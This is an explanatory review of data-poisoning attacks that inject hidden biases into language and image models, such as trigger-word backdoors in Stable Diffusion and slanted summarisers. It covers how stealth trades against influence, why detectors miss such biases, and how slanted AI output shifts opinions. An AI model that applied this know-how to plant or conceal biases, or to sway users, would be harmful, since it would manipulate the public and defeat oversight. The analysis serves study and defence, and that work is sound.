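# How often a poisoned model shows its injected bias: the trade-off between influence and detection

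## What is an injected bias, and how is its strength measured?

Generative AI models learn from examples how to write text or draw pictures in answer to a user's request. In data poisoning, an attacker places chosen examples in a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker may want the model to answer in gibberish, or may want to give it a slant, so that a chatbot recommends one car maker more often than it otherwise would or flatters a particular politician in its summaries. An injected bias is a slant that someone added on purpose, as opposed to one that the model picked up from ordinary data.

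A poisoned model need not show its injected bias in every output. Some researchers argue that an attacker would not want it to, since users may notice a bias that appears every time, though one that rarely appears has little effect. To check this argument, we need to distinguish the several ways researchers measure the "strength" of a poisoned model, which are easy to confuse.

### How examples shape a model

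A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token in an enormous amount of text, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Fine-tuning then uses a smaller, more specialised set of examples, often requests paired with good responses, to train the model to answer a question instead of merely continuing the text. Poisoned examples can enter at either stage, according to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They add that developers now commonly scrape training text from a wide range of public sources, which gives attackers many places to plant poisoned examples.

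A trained language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software usually chooses among them at random, so the same request can produce different answers. An injected bias therefore has a rate, which is the share of relevant answers in which it appears. If the poisoned examples pair questions about laptops with praise for one brand, the model becomes more likely to praise that brand when asked about laptops, but will not necessarily do so every time.

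An older way to deliberately slant a language model is to fine-tune it on a large body of text that already expresses the desired view. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, introduced a slant that needs no such text and appears only when the input contains a word the attacker has chosen. Earlier backdoor attacks made a model give a plainly wrong answer whenever a chosen signal appeared in the input, such as a false label for any image with a certain pattern in it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov pointed out that a news article has many acceptable summaries, so a model can pick a slanted one and still do its job. They altered a summarising model to write positively about any article containing a chosen word. A separate sentiment classifier rated 41.2 percent of the original model's summaries as positive, compared with 65.3 percent of the altered model's summaries when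 the word was present and 40.3 percent when it was absent. On articles with the word, a standard quality score, which counts overlap with human-written summaries, fell only from 41.7 to 40.2.

In most of that work, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov changed the training procedure itself, which Vassilev and colleagues classify as model poisoning rather than data poisoning. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tested data poisoning by adding about 80,000 slanted summaries to a training set of about 204,000 examples. A model trained on the mixture wrote positive summaries 53.7 percent of the time when the word appeared. This effect was about half as large as the one from changing the training procedure, and it took a set in which more than a quarter of the examples were slanted.

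### Triggered and always-on biases

The chosen word in that experiment is a trigger, which is the word, word pair or topic in a request that switches on the injected bias. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes triggers made of specific words from those based on a subject. With a word trigger, a user who phrases the question without those words gets the ordinary answer, whereas a topic trigger is activated by any request about, say, a given politician, however it is worded.

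Other injected biases have no trigger. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) describes an attack called belief manipulation, which makes a model favour one product or factual claim over an alternative for any user who asks about that comparison. Such a bias is always on, but a preference between two aircraft makers, for example, can show only when the answer concerns aircraft makers. To a user, it can therefore look much like a bias triggered by a topic.

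The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues defines a "trojan", a near-synonym of backdoor, and states that its trigger must be rare in normal operation, so that it neither harms the model's ordinary performance nor makes users suspicious. A rare trigger suits an attacker who plans to type it in person, but not one who wants to sway the public, because the bias won't reach people if nobody else uses the trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore assumed that the trigger would be a name or word that occurs naturally in other people's text, which means the attacker can't control how often it occurs.

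### Four things that "strength" can mean

The poison fraction is the share of training examples that the attacker supplied. It describes the attacker's effort and does not directly measure outputs, although a larger fraction generally raises the bias rate up to a point. Papers define it differently. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, divide the number of poisoned examples by the number of all training examples. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, count tokens instead. If one example in a hundred is poisoned, and it has 40 tokens while each of the others has 400, the poison fraction is 1 percent by examples and about 0.1 percent by tokens.

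The bias rate is the share of a model's outputs, for a given set of requests, that show the target feature. If k of n outputs show it, the bias rate is k/n. The definition also applies to an untouched model, and Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, use it for images with and without their attack. The baseline rate is the bias rate of the same model without the attack. If p₁ is the poisoned model's bias rate on requests with the trigger and p₀ is the baseline rate, the lift is p₁ − p₀.

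Leaving out the baseline can make a weak attack look powerful. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov repeated their experiment on American patents, the altered model gave positive summaries of 91.7 percent of the documents with the trigger, compared with 65.3 percent for news articles. But the original model already gave positive summaries of 83.6 percent of the patents. The lift was therefore 8.1 percentage points for patents, about a third of the 24.1 points for news.

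Intensity is how strongly a single output shows the bias. It can vary between summaries that a count would treat as equally positive, as two examples from Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov show. In a summary about a lion that escaped from a national park, the altered model called the animal "badass" where the original model had called it "three-year-old", but the news stayed the same. In a summary about a Scottish town and the waste heaps of its old shale mines, the altered model wrote of a strong sense of optimism about the town's future.

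Many papers report an "attack success rate", which may be a bias rate or may combine the rate with intensity. In Fendley and colleagues' general definition, a scoring function assigns each output a number from 0 to 1, and the success rate is the average score. If the function returns only 0 or 1, the average is a bias rate. If it also returns values in between, an average of 0.5 could mean that half the outputs are blatantly biased and half are clean, or that every output is mildly slanted, although a user would experience those two models very differently.

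A percentage can also be based on a model's probabilities rather than its outputs. Graf and colleagues tested an always-on preference between two companies by taking pairs of sentences that were identical except that the company names were swapped, and checking which version the model considered more probable. Their score, which runs from 0 to 100 percent, averages the results over 20 pairs. A model that considered the attacker's version slightly more probable in every pair would score 100 percent, but if it chose between the two sentences according to those probabilities, it would pick the attacker's version only slightly more than half the time. The score shows that a preference exists and which company it favours, but it is not a bias rate.

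### From bias rate to exposure

The fourth quantity has to do with the users. Let q be the share of a person's requests that contain the trigger. That person's overall exposure E, meaning the share of all the outputs they receive that show the target feature, is

E = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀

The first term covers requests with the trigger, and the second covers all other requests. Rearranging the formula gives E = p₀ + q × (p₁ − p₀), so the attack adds q times the lift (p₁ − p₀) to what the user would have seen anyway.

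In an invented example, a shopping assistant mentions a certain brand in 5 percent of its answers before any attack, and a user sends it 1,000 requests over a year. One attacker ties the brand to a rare trigger, which appears in 2 percent of the requests, and reaches a bias rate of 90 percent on those. Another attacker uses a common trigger, which appears in 20 percent of the requests, and reaches a bias rate of only 30 percent on those.

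| | Requests with trigger | Brand mentions in those | Brand mentions in the rest | Total | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | – | 50 | 5.0% |
| Rare trigger, 90% bias rate | 20 | 18 | 49 | 67 | 6.7% |
| Common trigger, 30% bias rate | 200 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 10.0% |

The 90 percent attack adds 17 mentions over the year, and the 30 percent attack adds 50. Even at a bias rate of 100 percent, the rare trigger would add only 19, because so few requests activate it.

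The formula makes two simplifying assumptions. It uses one baseline rate for all requests, although a laptop brand comes up more often in questions about laptops than in other questions. It also assumes no spillover, meaning that the attack does not change how often the bias appears on requests the attacker did not target. In real models, the bias can become more or less common on those requests. In the patent experiment, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's training procedure pushed the model away from positive wording when the trigger was absent, and the share of positive summaries on such documents fell from 83.6 to 44.3 percent. With their figures, the formula implies that a reader would have seen fewer positive summaries than before the attack unless the trigger appeared in more than about 83 percent of the documents.

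Published studies of poisoning usually report p₁ and often p₀, but little about q, which depends on what people actually ask. Some evidence on q comes from *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026), which used AI classifiers to sort 4.3 million conversations from three public collections. Political content appeared in 3.3 percent of conversations in WildChat, a set of exchanges with public ChatGPT services; 3.9 percent in LMSYS-Chat, which comes from a site where people compare models; and 18.7 percent in ShareChat, a set of conversations that users chose to share by public link. Elections and voting accounted for 4.8 percent of the political conversations in WildChat, or about one in 630 of all WildChat conversations. A trigger limited to one candidate's name would presumably be rarer still.

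These numbers are only a rough guide to scale. Zu counts a conversation as political if a single message in it is, so the share of individual requests may differ, and none of the three collections is a representative sample of users. Averages also obscure the people who discuss politics most, who matter most here. In WildChat, politics came up in 2.6 percent of the conversations with a single user message and in 12.4 percent of those with eleven or more. Someone who talks politics with a chatbot every evening has a q many times the average and gets proportionally more of any bias tied to the subject.

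### Who might notice

Three groups could detect an injected bias: the model's users, its developer, and outside testers such as academic researchers, auditors, or companies thinking of adopting the model.

Users see only the answers to their own requests. They seldom ask the same thing a hundred times, and they have no clean copy of the model to compare with, so they know neither p₁ nor p₀. They may still spot the bias in ordinary use without being told to look for one (casual notice). A single very intense output might be enough, or a mild one that recurs.

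The developer might find the poisoned examples by inspecting the training data, though Vassilev and colleagues warn that this may be very difficult in a large collection. Outside testers generally have to work from the model's behaviour. They can send as many requests as their budget allows and put a suspected trigger in every one, which sets q to 1 if they have guessed the right trigger. For this reason, the detection method that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed needs a list of candidate triggers.

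An attack can be well hidden from one of these groups and obvious to another, but the word "stealthy" tends to obscure the difference. Fendley and colleagues found authors using it both for poison that is hard to detect and for attacks that affect only a small part of the data. A small poison fraction makes the developer's search harder, but it doesn't stop a user from noticing that every answer praises the same brand.

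The developer may also be the attacker. Das and colleagues study the case where a company or group slants its own model for ideological reasons and releases it for others to download. This attacker doesn't need to keep the poison fraction low, because nobody else inspects the training data. Users and outside testers must then detect the bias by examining only the finished model.

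## Why would a bias rate near 100 percent give an attack away?

In *Injecting Bias in Text-To-Image Models via Composite-Trigger Backdoors*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) argued that users of an image generator become more likely to notice a bias as its rate approaches 100 percent. A careful attacker would therefore raise the rate above that of a clean model, but keep it far enough below 100 percent that people don't notice. The study later appeared at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, as *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2025).

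The experiments used two versions of Stable Diffusion, a freely downloadable model that draws a picture from a written request, or prompt. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the prompt, so different starting noise gives a different picture. The prompt "a doctor reading" doesn't specify the doctor's skin colour, age or clothes, so the model fills these in according to what it learned in training. Naseh and colleagues poisoned the model to fill in one such detail in a particular way whenever two trigger words appeared together. The words "doctor" and "reading" were meant to produce a doctor with dark skin, and "Einstein" and "writing" were meant to produce Einstein in a top hat.

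### Two senses of "undetectable"

Naseh and colleagues give two senses in which such an attack is hard to detect. One concerns individual pictures. The researchers argue that users mainly care whether a picture matches the prompt, so they tend to overlook the rest when it does. If someone asks for a fluffy dog, for example, the poisoned model still draws a dog, though usually of one breed.

To measure the match, they used CLIPScore, which relies on CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns a text into a list of numbers and a picture into another list of the same length. Its training pushes the two lists to point in similar directions when the text describes the picture. If t is the list for the text and v the list for the picture, the score comes from the cosine of the angle between them:

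cos(t, v) = (t · v) / (|t| × |v|)

The cosine is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Naseh and colleagues report averages of roughly 19 to 22, which appear to be cosines multiplied by 100.

The attack barely changed these averages. In the five categories of the 2024 version, the poisoned model scored lower than the clean one on prompts with both trigger words, but by at most 0.13 points (from 21.35 to 21.22, for pictures of professors). The choice of prompts had a much larger effect, as the clean model scored about two points lower on prompts about doctors reading than on a general set of prompts.

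This is good evidence that the poisoned model still followed its prompts, but poor evidence about whether people would notice the bias. CLIPScore compares each picture only with its prompt, and the prompt doesn't mention skin colour or hats, so a picture of Einstein writing in a top hat still matches a prompt for Einstein writing. The average would also be about the same whether the hat appeared in a tenth of the pictures or in all of them, since CLIP scores each picture separately.

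The bias rate matters for the other sense of "undetectable", which is whether people notice the bias across many pictures. Naseh and colleagues don't explain why repetition would alert people, but the likely reason is that people expect details they didn't specify to vary. If a user asks for ten pictures of a doctor reading and all ten share some unrequested detail, it looks like a rule, whereas even one exception would suggest that chance is involved. A user who dislikes the detail also can't get rid of it by asking for another picture.

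On this account, what looks suspicious depends on what the user expected. Nearly every picture of Einstein shows him with a moustache, and nobody takes that as a sign of tampering. A high rate can also occur without an attack. *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, 2025) cites an earlier finding that more than 80 percent of Stable Diffusion's pictures of detainees showed people with dark skin. A user who noticed that pattern might reasonably blame ordinary training data. A rate near 100 percent therefore helps users notice a bias more than it helps them suspect an attack.

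### The rates in the experiments

Naseh and colleagues measured the bias rate in two ways. In a test added in a later revision, they used a single prompt for each category and generated 1,000 pictures from different starting noise. The bias rates ranged from 74.3 to 100 percent and averaged about 94 percent. In the main test, they used 300 prompts of varying length for each category and generated 20 pictures from each prompt, or 6,000 per category. The rates were much lower, at 47.4 to 80.8 percent.

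The table gives the main test results for prompts with both trigger words. The yellow wall comes from the later revision, and the lifts and ratios follow from the published rates.

| Trigger words | Target feature | Clean model | Poisoned model | Lift (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor, reading | Dark-skinned doctor | 18.2% | 80.8% | 62.6 | 4.4 |
| professor, cinematic | Female professor | 8.6% | 68.5% | 60.0 | 8.0 |
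| president, writing | Bald president in a red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% | 52.6 | 5.4 |
| Einstein, writing | Einstein in a top hat | 6.9% | 47.4% | 40.4 | 6.8 |
| president, writing | Yellow wall | 13.5% | 50.2% | 36.7 | 3.7 |
| Chinese, eating | Old Chinese person | 44.0% | 68.8% | 24.8 | 1.6 |

The poisoned rates for the female professor and the old Chinese person are almost identical, but the clean model already drew an old person in 44 percent of the pictures. Poisoning multiplied that rate by 1.6, compared with 8 for female professors. A high baseline also limits how much any attack can raise the rate. Even a bias rate of 100 percent would have raised the rate for old people by only 56 points, or a factor of 2.3.

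Someone who had used both models would find the change in that category harder to notice too. The share of old people would rise from somewhat under half of the pictures to about two thirds, while the share of women among the professors would rise from one in twelve to about two thirds. The smaller change also does less for the attacker.

The difference between the two tests casts doubt on the idea that a moderate average rate keeps users from noticing the bias. A user is more likely to ask for several pictures from one prompt than to type 300 different prompts about doctors reading, so what they notice depends on the rate for that one prompt. The single-prompt test suggests that this rate can be close to 100 percent even when the average over many prompts is not. At 94 percent, four pictures in a row would all show the feature about 78 percent of the time.

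An average of 68.8 percent could mean that every prompt has a rate near 69 percent, or that about two thirds of prompts have a rate near 100 percent and the rest near zero. Each user would see a mixture of biased and unbiased pictures only in the first case. The averages in the table can't show which case is closer to the truth, and one prompt per category is weak evidence because those prompts may have been unusually responsive.

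### Did anyone choose these rates?

Naseh and colleagues write that the attack should produce "a reasonable number of biased outputs, carefully calibrated to avoid overt bias". Their experiments show little sign of calibration. They used the same number of poisoned pictures in each category, and the bias rates ranged from 47 to 81 percent. They never name a rate that would be too high. Their automated procedure for building a poisoned model rejects the result if the measured bias falls below a minimum, but it has no maximum. When they discuss how the number of poisoned pictures affects the attack, they consider the bias rate with both trigger words, the bias rate with only one, and the cost, but not the chance that users will notice.

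The middling rates therefore seem to be whatever the training happened to produce. Naseh and colleagues still treat them as a sign of stealth. They write that a steady CLIPScore and a bias rate that is not excessively high together suggest a significant level of undetectability. This assumes that people overlook a bias at such rates, which has to be tested. By the same standard, the single-prompt rates of up to 100 percent should count against the attack's stealth, yet Naseh and colleagues present them as promising results.

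Nobody in the 2024 experiments acted as an ordinary user. People did examine 500 pictures, but only to check the software's counts, so they knew what to look for. In the abstract of the final version, Naseh and colleagues mention "various aspects" of detectability and the difficulty of detecting biased images without knowing the bias in advance, but no study of users.

*AutoDebias* (Cai, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of at least one automatic detector, OpenBias, which uses a language model to propose possible biases from captions and a second model to look for them in the pictures. OpenBias did not reliably find the injected biases. This result is useful evidence about outside testers, but a person looking at the pictures might miss biases that the software finds, or find ones it misses.

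The argument also depends on who the attacker is. Naseh and colleagues consider an employee of the developer, the company itself, an outsider who puts poisoned pictures online, and someone who releases an altered copy of an open model. They point out that a company that slants its own free service risks little if people eventually find out, and cares mainly about spreading the bias. It therefore has little reason to give up influence for stealth. The outsider has more to lose from discovery, since the developer could remove the pictures and retrain. The outsider also has much less control over the bias rate, because someone else trains the model. All the rates in the table come from experiments in which the attacker controls the training.

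### Few users would see the full trigger

The attack is hard to notice partly because each trigger is a pair of words that rarely appear together. Naseh and colleagues counted the trigger words in about 7 million prompts that people sent to Midjourney, a commercial image generator. "Doctor" appeared in 12,482 prompts and "reading" in 18,614, but only 3 prompts contained both. The other pairs in the 2024 version appeared between 0 and 8 times. The researchers couldn't find enough real prompts with both trigger words for their main test, so they had GPT-4 write all the test prompts.

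They see rarity as an obstacle for testers. They calculate that 1,000 common words give 1,000,000 possible two-word combinations, and a tester would need many pictures for each. (If word order doesn't matter and a word can't pair with itself, the number is 499,500, which is hardly more manageable.) But they also say they chose natural combinations so that users would be more likely to activate the bias. The Midjourney counts suggest that the combinations they chose are too rare for users to activate it often.

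With a trigger this rare, hardly any user would activate the bias on two separate occasions, and someone who sees only one biased picture can't tell whether the bias rate is 50 or 100 percent. A high rate makes the attack easier to notice only if the trigger is common enough for somebody to see a pattern.

Most of the extra biased pictures would come from spillover onto prompts with only one of the two words. When a prompt contained "doctor" but not "reading", the poisoned model drew a dark-skinned person 33.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.6 percent for the clean model. For "reading" without "doctor", the figures were 31.1 and 9.8 percent. If each of the Midjourney prompts had produced one picture at these rates, the poisoning would have added about 6,100 pictures with the target feature from prompts with one of the words, and about 2 from prompts with both.

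The calculation is rough, since the test prompts may not resemble what people send to Midjourney, but the imbalance is too large for that to matter much. The spillover was strongest for "professor". Even without "cinematic" in the prompt, the share of pictures showing a woman rose from 14.7 to 59.7 percent. Naseh and colleagues regard this as a limitation of the attack, but not a critical one. It may still be the study's most important result for whether people would casually notice the bias, because these are the prompts they write. The bias rates on these prompts are well below 100 percent only because they result from spillover.

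### A detector that depends on a high rate

For software, a high bias rate can give an attack away by design. Cai and colleagues built a detector that draws several pictures from a prompt and asks a vision model to list features that appear unusually often. It flags a feature only if the feature occurs in at least three pictures and

share of pictures with the feature − expected share > 0.6

This is a threshold on the lift if the expected share matches the clean model's rate. In that case, only the dark-skinned doctor in the table exceeds the threshold on average, with a lift of 62.6 points. The female professor falls just short, at 59.95 before rounding. With only a few pictures per prompt, chance would push some of the other features over the threshold in some runs and keep the doctor below it in others. The detector would miss the old Chinese person bias even if it appeared in every picture,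 because the expected share is 0.44 and the difference can never exceed 0.56.

Cai and colleagues report that their detector identified injected biases with 91.6 percent accuracy on a benchmark of 17 attacks. However, they had human annotators select pictures that contained only the target biases and remove ambiguous cases. The benchmark therefore tests whether a detector can recognise a clearly visible bias, which is easier than finding one that appears in only some pictures.

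They also describe the threat differently from Naseh and colleagues. They say the attack is stealthy because the pictures match the prompts and the triggers are ordinary words, and they don't mention a restrained bias rate. They describe injected biases as consistent and natural biases as statistical overrepresentation. Consistency would be a good clue to tampering if that contrast were entirely reliable, but the detainee pictures show that a model can also pick up a very consistent bias from ordinary data.

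### Hiding the bias inside each picture

Huang hides the bias by making it subtle in each picture instead of leaving it out of some pictures. The attack adds a module to a finished model, so it needs no poisoned data. An image generator first converts the prompt into numbers. Huang computes a direction in advance that corresponds to the desired bias, and the module shifts the numbers in that direction, adjusting the shift to suit each prompt.

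The resulting bias doesn't have to appear as the same visual sign in every image. In a hypothetical case, a gloomy bias might appear as rain in a street scene and as a bowed head in a portrait. Huang also applies the method to explicit biases such as gender, aiming to make their signs more subtle and varied.

With this design, the attacker doesn't have to leave some pictures clean. A user could get a gloomy picture every time and see no repetition, because rain and a bowed head don't look like the same feature. The argument about rates depends on people recognising the bias as a single recurring feature. If they can't, a rate of 100 percent may give them very little to notice. A researcher would also find the rate hard to calculate, since somebody has to decide which pictures count as gloomy.

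Huang reports that the changes are well concealed and preserve the meaning of the prompt. As with CLIPScore, preserved meaning shows that users get what they asked for. Testing whether they would sense that something was off would require experiments with people.

A brand logo is much easier to recognise from one picture to the next. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, 2025) inserted logos into existing training pictures so that they were hard to notice. Models trained on those pictures then drew the logos without any trigger in the prompt. The attack works because image generators tend to reproduce visual patterns that recur in their training data, even when prompts don't mention them.

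Users never see the training pictures. In a finished picture, they might miss a small logo on a mug but would probably notice a large one across a shirt. Because the bias has no trigger, far more people could see it than a bias triggered by "doctor" and "reading". Both how the logo looks in each picture and how often it appears therefore matter more.

### Rate and intensity as separate routes to notice

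A user may notice a bias because one output is odd or because many outputs are alike. Intensity matters most to the first route, and the bias rate to the second. A simple model of the first shows how different the two can be. Suppose that a biased output makes a user suspicious with probability s, which is higher for more intense outputs. If the bias rate is p and the outputs are independent, the chance that at least one of n outputs makes the user suspicious is

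1 − (1 − p × s)ⁿ

For a user who receives 20 outputs, a blatant bias with an invented s of 0.5 that appears in a tenth of outputs would arouse suspicion 64 percent of the time, while a mild bias with an invented s of 0.005 that appears in every output would do so less than 10 percent of the time. In this model, halving the rate has the same effect as halving s, and the chance of suspicion doesn't jump as either nears 100 percent.

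The formula leaves out repetition, which worried Naseh and colleagues. Someone who would never question one picture of a doctor might question the twentieth with the same unrequested detail. For a bias like this, s grows as similar outputs accumulate, and a few outputs without the detail might keep it low. A lower rate could then help the attacker more than the formula implies, though it would do much less to hide a bias that looks wrong the first time.

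The attacks in the table probably differ in how easy they are to spot in a single picture. Einstein's top hat had the lowest poisoned rate of the six, at 47.4 percent, but may well be the easiest to spot. The dark-skinned doctor had the highest, at 80.8 percent, but a person who saw only one of those pictures would have no reason to suspect anything.

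## How much bias is enough to influence people?

The case for a moderate bias rate rests partly on the idea that a bias that seldom appears has little effect. That depends on what counts as an effect. A bias can matter because it changes what one reader thinks or does, or because changes too small for any one reader to notice add up across many readers.

In a two-candidate election with 10 million voters and a margin of 50,000 votes, 25,001 people switching from the winner to the loser would reverse the result, since each switch changes the margin by two. If a million of the voters use a slanted chatbot, the attacker needs to get only about 2.5 percent of them to switch. The same number of switches would not change the result if the margin were a million votes.

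### A simple model of total influence

The simplest way to add up the changes is

total influence = users × exposures per user × average effect per exposure

An exposure here is one extra biased output that a user would not have received from the clean model. If N users each send r requests, the attack adds r × q × (p₁ − p₀) biased outputs per user, where q is again the share of requests with the trigger. With e for the average change in opinion per biased output, the total is

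T = N × r × q × (p₁ − p₀) × e

As an invented example, suppose a million users each send 10 requests with the trigger in a year, and an attack raises the share of biased outputs by 30 percentage points. Each user then receives three extra biased outputs on average. If each one shifts the user's opinion by 0.01 points on a five-point scale, the average user shifts by 0.03 points, and the total across all users is 30,000 points.

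This model has no minimum bias rate for influence. Halving the lift halves the influence, and an attacker can make up for it by reaching twice as many users. But the total doesn't show how the change is distributed. The 30,000 points could come from everyone moving by 0.03 points, which might change few votes, or from 30,000 people moving by a whole point, which might change many.

The model also assumes that a user's fiftieth exposure has the same effect as the first. That assumption fails if repetition changes the effect, if opinions have little room left to move, or if users notice the bias and stop trusting the poisoned model. To judge how serious these problems are, we can start with the effect of a single slanted text.

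### Slanted summaries and conversations

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 people in the United States read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Participants read either Wikipedia's text or one of three versions by OpenAI's GPT-4o: a default summary, one with a liberal framing or one with a conservative framing. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. After each summary, participants answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

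| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual answers (their standard deviation). If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.28 means that a random reader of the liberal summaries would give more liberal answers than a random Wikipedia reader about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. A change of this size would not be noticeable in one person, but it came from a short text about events that few people have strong feelings about.

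The liberal summaries moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The conservative summaries had a statistically significant effect only on conservative readers. The evidence for an effect of the default summaries is the weakest, because that effect disappeared when Shu and colleagues analyzed the three groups separately.

The right baseline for an injected bias is the clean model's output, not Wikipedia, because that output is what poisoning changes. GPT-4o's default summaries already leaned slightly liberal. Compared with those summaries, the liberal framing added only about 0.10 points, while the conservative framing subtracted 0.21. The same slant can therefore have a larger or smaller effect depending on what the clean model would have written.

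A conversation can have a larger effect, at least when people want advice. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recruited 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans. Each talked to a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants had to send at least three messages, and sent five on average.

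In one task, participants gave their views on two obscure political topics before and after asking the chatbot about them. When the topic was one that conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage (a marriage that is harder to end), the conservative chatbot made Democrats more favourable to it. Their odds of a more conservative shift were about 2.7 times those of Democrats who used the neutral chatbot. On topics that liberals usually support, the odds of a more conservative shift were about four times as high with the conservative chatbot as with the neutral one, for members of both parties.

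In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four public services, and could revise their budget after discussing it with the chatbot. On average, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points of the budget and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who used the liberal one gave education 5.0 points more and cut public safety by 6.6. These changes are measured from each group's first budget, and all four differed significantly from the changes people made with the neutral chatbot.

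About half of the participants asked for the chatbot's opinion on the budget, which may help explain why the chatbots influenced them so much. The slant was also strong and constant. When Fisher and colleagues gave the three chatbots a political questionnaire, the neutral one declined to take a position on 76 percent of the questions, compared with 6 percent for the conservative one and none for the liberal one. Because nearly every answer was slanted, the experiment can't show how much influence a chatbot would have if it slanted only one answer in five.

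### Skewed pictures

Experiments with pictures come closer to testing the effect of a rate, because the bias lies in the proportions of a set, such as the share of doctors who are male. A single picture of a male doctor isn't slanted in the way a summary can be.

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, asked people what percentage of workers in various occupations were women. Two weeks later, they showed the same people a set of image search results for each occupation and immediately asked again. Each set had eight pictures, and the researchers prepared up to seven mixes of men and women per occupation, from all men to all women. The answers fitted this equation, with all quantities as shares between 0 and 1:

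later estimate = 0.074 + 0.803 × earlier estimate + 0.070 × share of women shown

Someone who saw only women would thus give an estimate 7 percentage points higher than someone with the same earlier estimate who saw only men. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, at roughly 2 to 12 points. Replacing one man with one woman in a set of eight would raise the estimate by less than a point. People's earlier beliefs, which were fairly accurate, affected their estimates far more than the pictures did.

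People are easier to sway about jobs they know nothing about. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, showed 130 Americans pictures of people in four unfamiliar professions, including peruker (a wig maker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). The people pictured were 90 percent men in some sets and 50 percent in others. Participants said a member of the profession was more likely to be a woman than a man 31 percent of the time after seeing the male-dominated set and 58 percent of the time after seeing the balanced one. When choosing between a male and a female job candidate, they were about 25 percentage points more likely to pick the woman after seeing the balanced set.

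A 40-point difference in the pictures thus moved these judgements by 27 points, whereas Kay and colleagues' equation implies a change of less than 3 points in people's estimates. The two measures differ, since a choice between two options can flip when the underlying belief moves only slightly, but prior knowledge probably also explains part of the gap. An attacker who promotes an unknown brand may therefore influence people more with each exposure than one who attacks a famous politician.

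The most direct evidence for AI pictures comes from Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They asked Stable Diffusion for portraits of a financial manager, and 85 percent of the results showed White men. In an experiment, 100 participants repeatedly chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. Each set had one face from each combination of two genders and three racial groups. Participants then looked at the AI portraits, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and made the choices again.

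The share of choices that went to White men rose from 32.4 to 38.2 percent. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns instead, it fell from 28.4 to 27.3 percent. The portraits therefore made a difference of about 7 percentage points. But nobody saw a balanced set of portraits, so the experiment measures the effect of seeing this set compared with seeing no managers. The effect of raising the share of White men from, say, 50 to 85 percent could be larger or smaller.

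This bias came from ordinary training data, but its rate of 85 percent is close to that of Naseh and colleagues' poisoned model, which drew dark-skinned doctors 80.8 percent of the time. A rate in that range can evidently influence people even when they see each picture only briefly.

### Repetition, saturation and distrust

Most of these experiments involved one short session, whereas a chatbot's regular users could see a bias hundreds of times. The effects that Shu and colleagues found are modest but could build up in people who often ask chatbots for facts, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, a press release about the study.

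Glickman and Sharot observed such a build-up in a different task. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but an AI trained for the task answered "more sad" about 65 percent of the time. Before seeing the AI's judgements, participants answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. They then completed 300 trials, giving their own judgement on each before seeing the AI's. They answered "more sad" in only 50.7 percent of the first 50 trials, but in 61.4 percent of the last 50.

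That growth fits the simple model, in which every exposure adds a little. It can't go on forever, partly because opinions may fade between exposures. If a fraction f of the accumulated shift fades between one relevant request and the next, the shift stops growing when new exposures just replace what has faded, at a level of

S = (p₁ − p₀) × e / f

With invented values of 0.1 points for e and 10 percent for f, a lift of 30 percentage points would hold the average user 0.3 points from their original view, however long they used the model. This shift is still proportional to the lift. But nobody knows f, because Glickman and Sharot didn't test how long the effect lasted, and Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate effects. In other media, long exposure to a slanted source can have lasting effects. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 led 3 to 8 percent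 of its viewers to vote Republican, more than the 2.5 percent needed in the invented election above.

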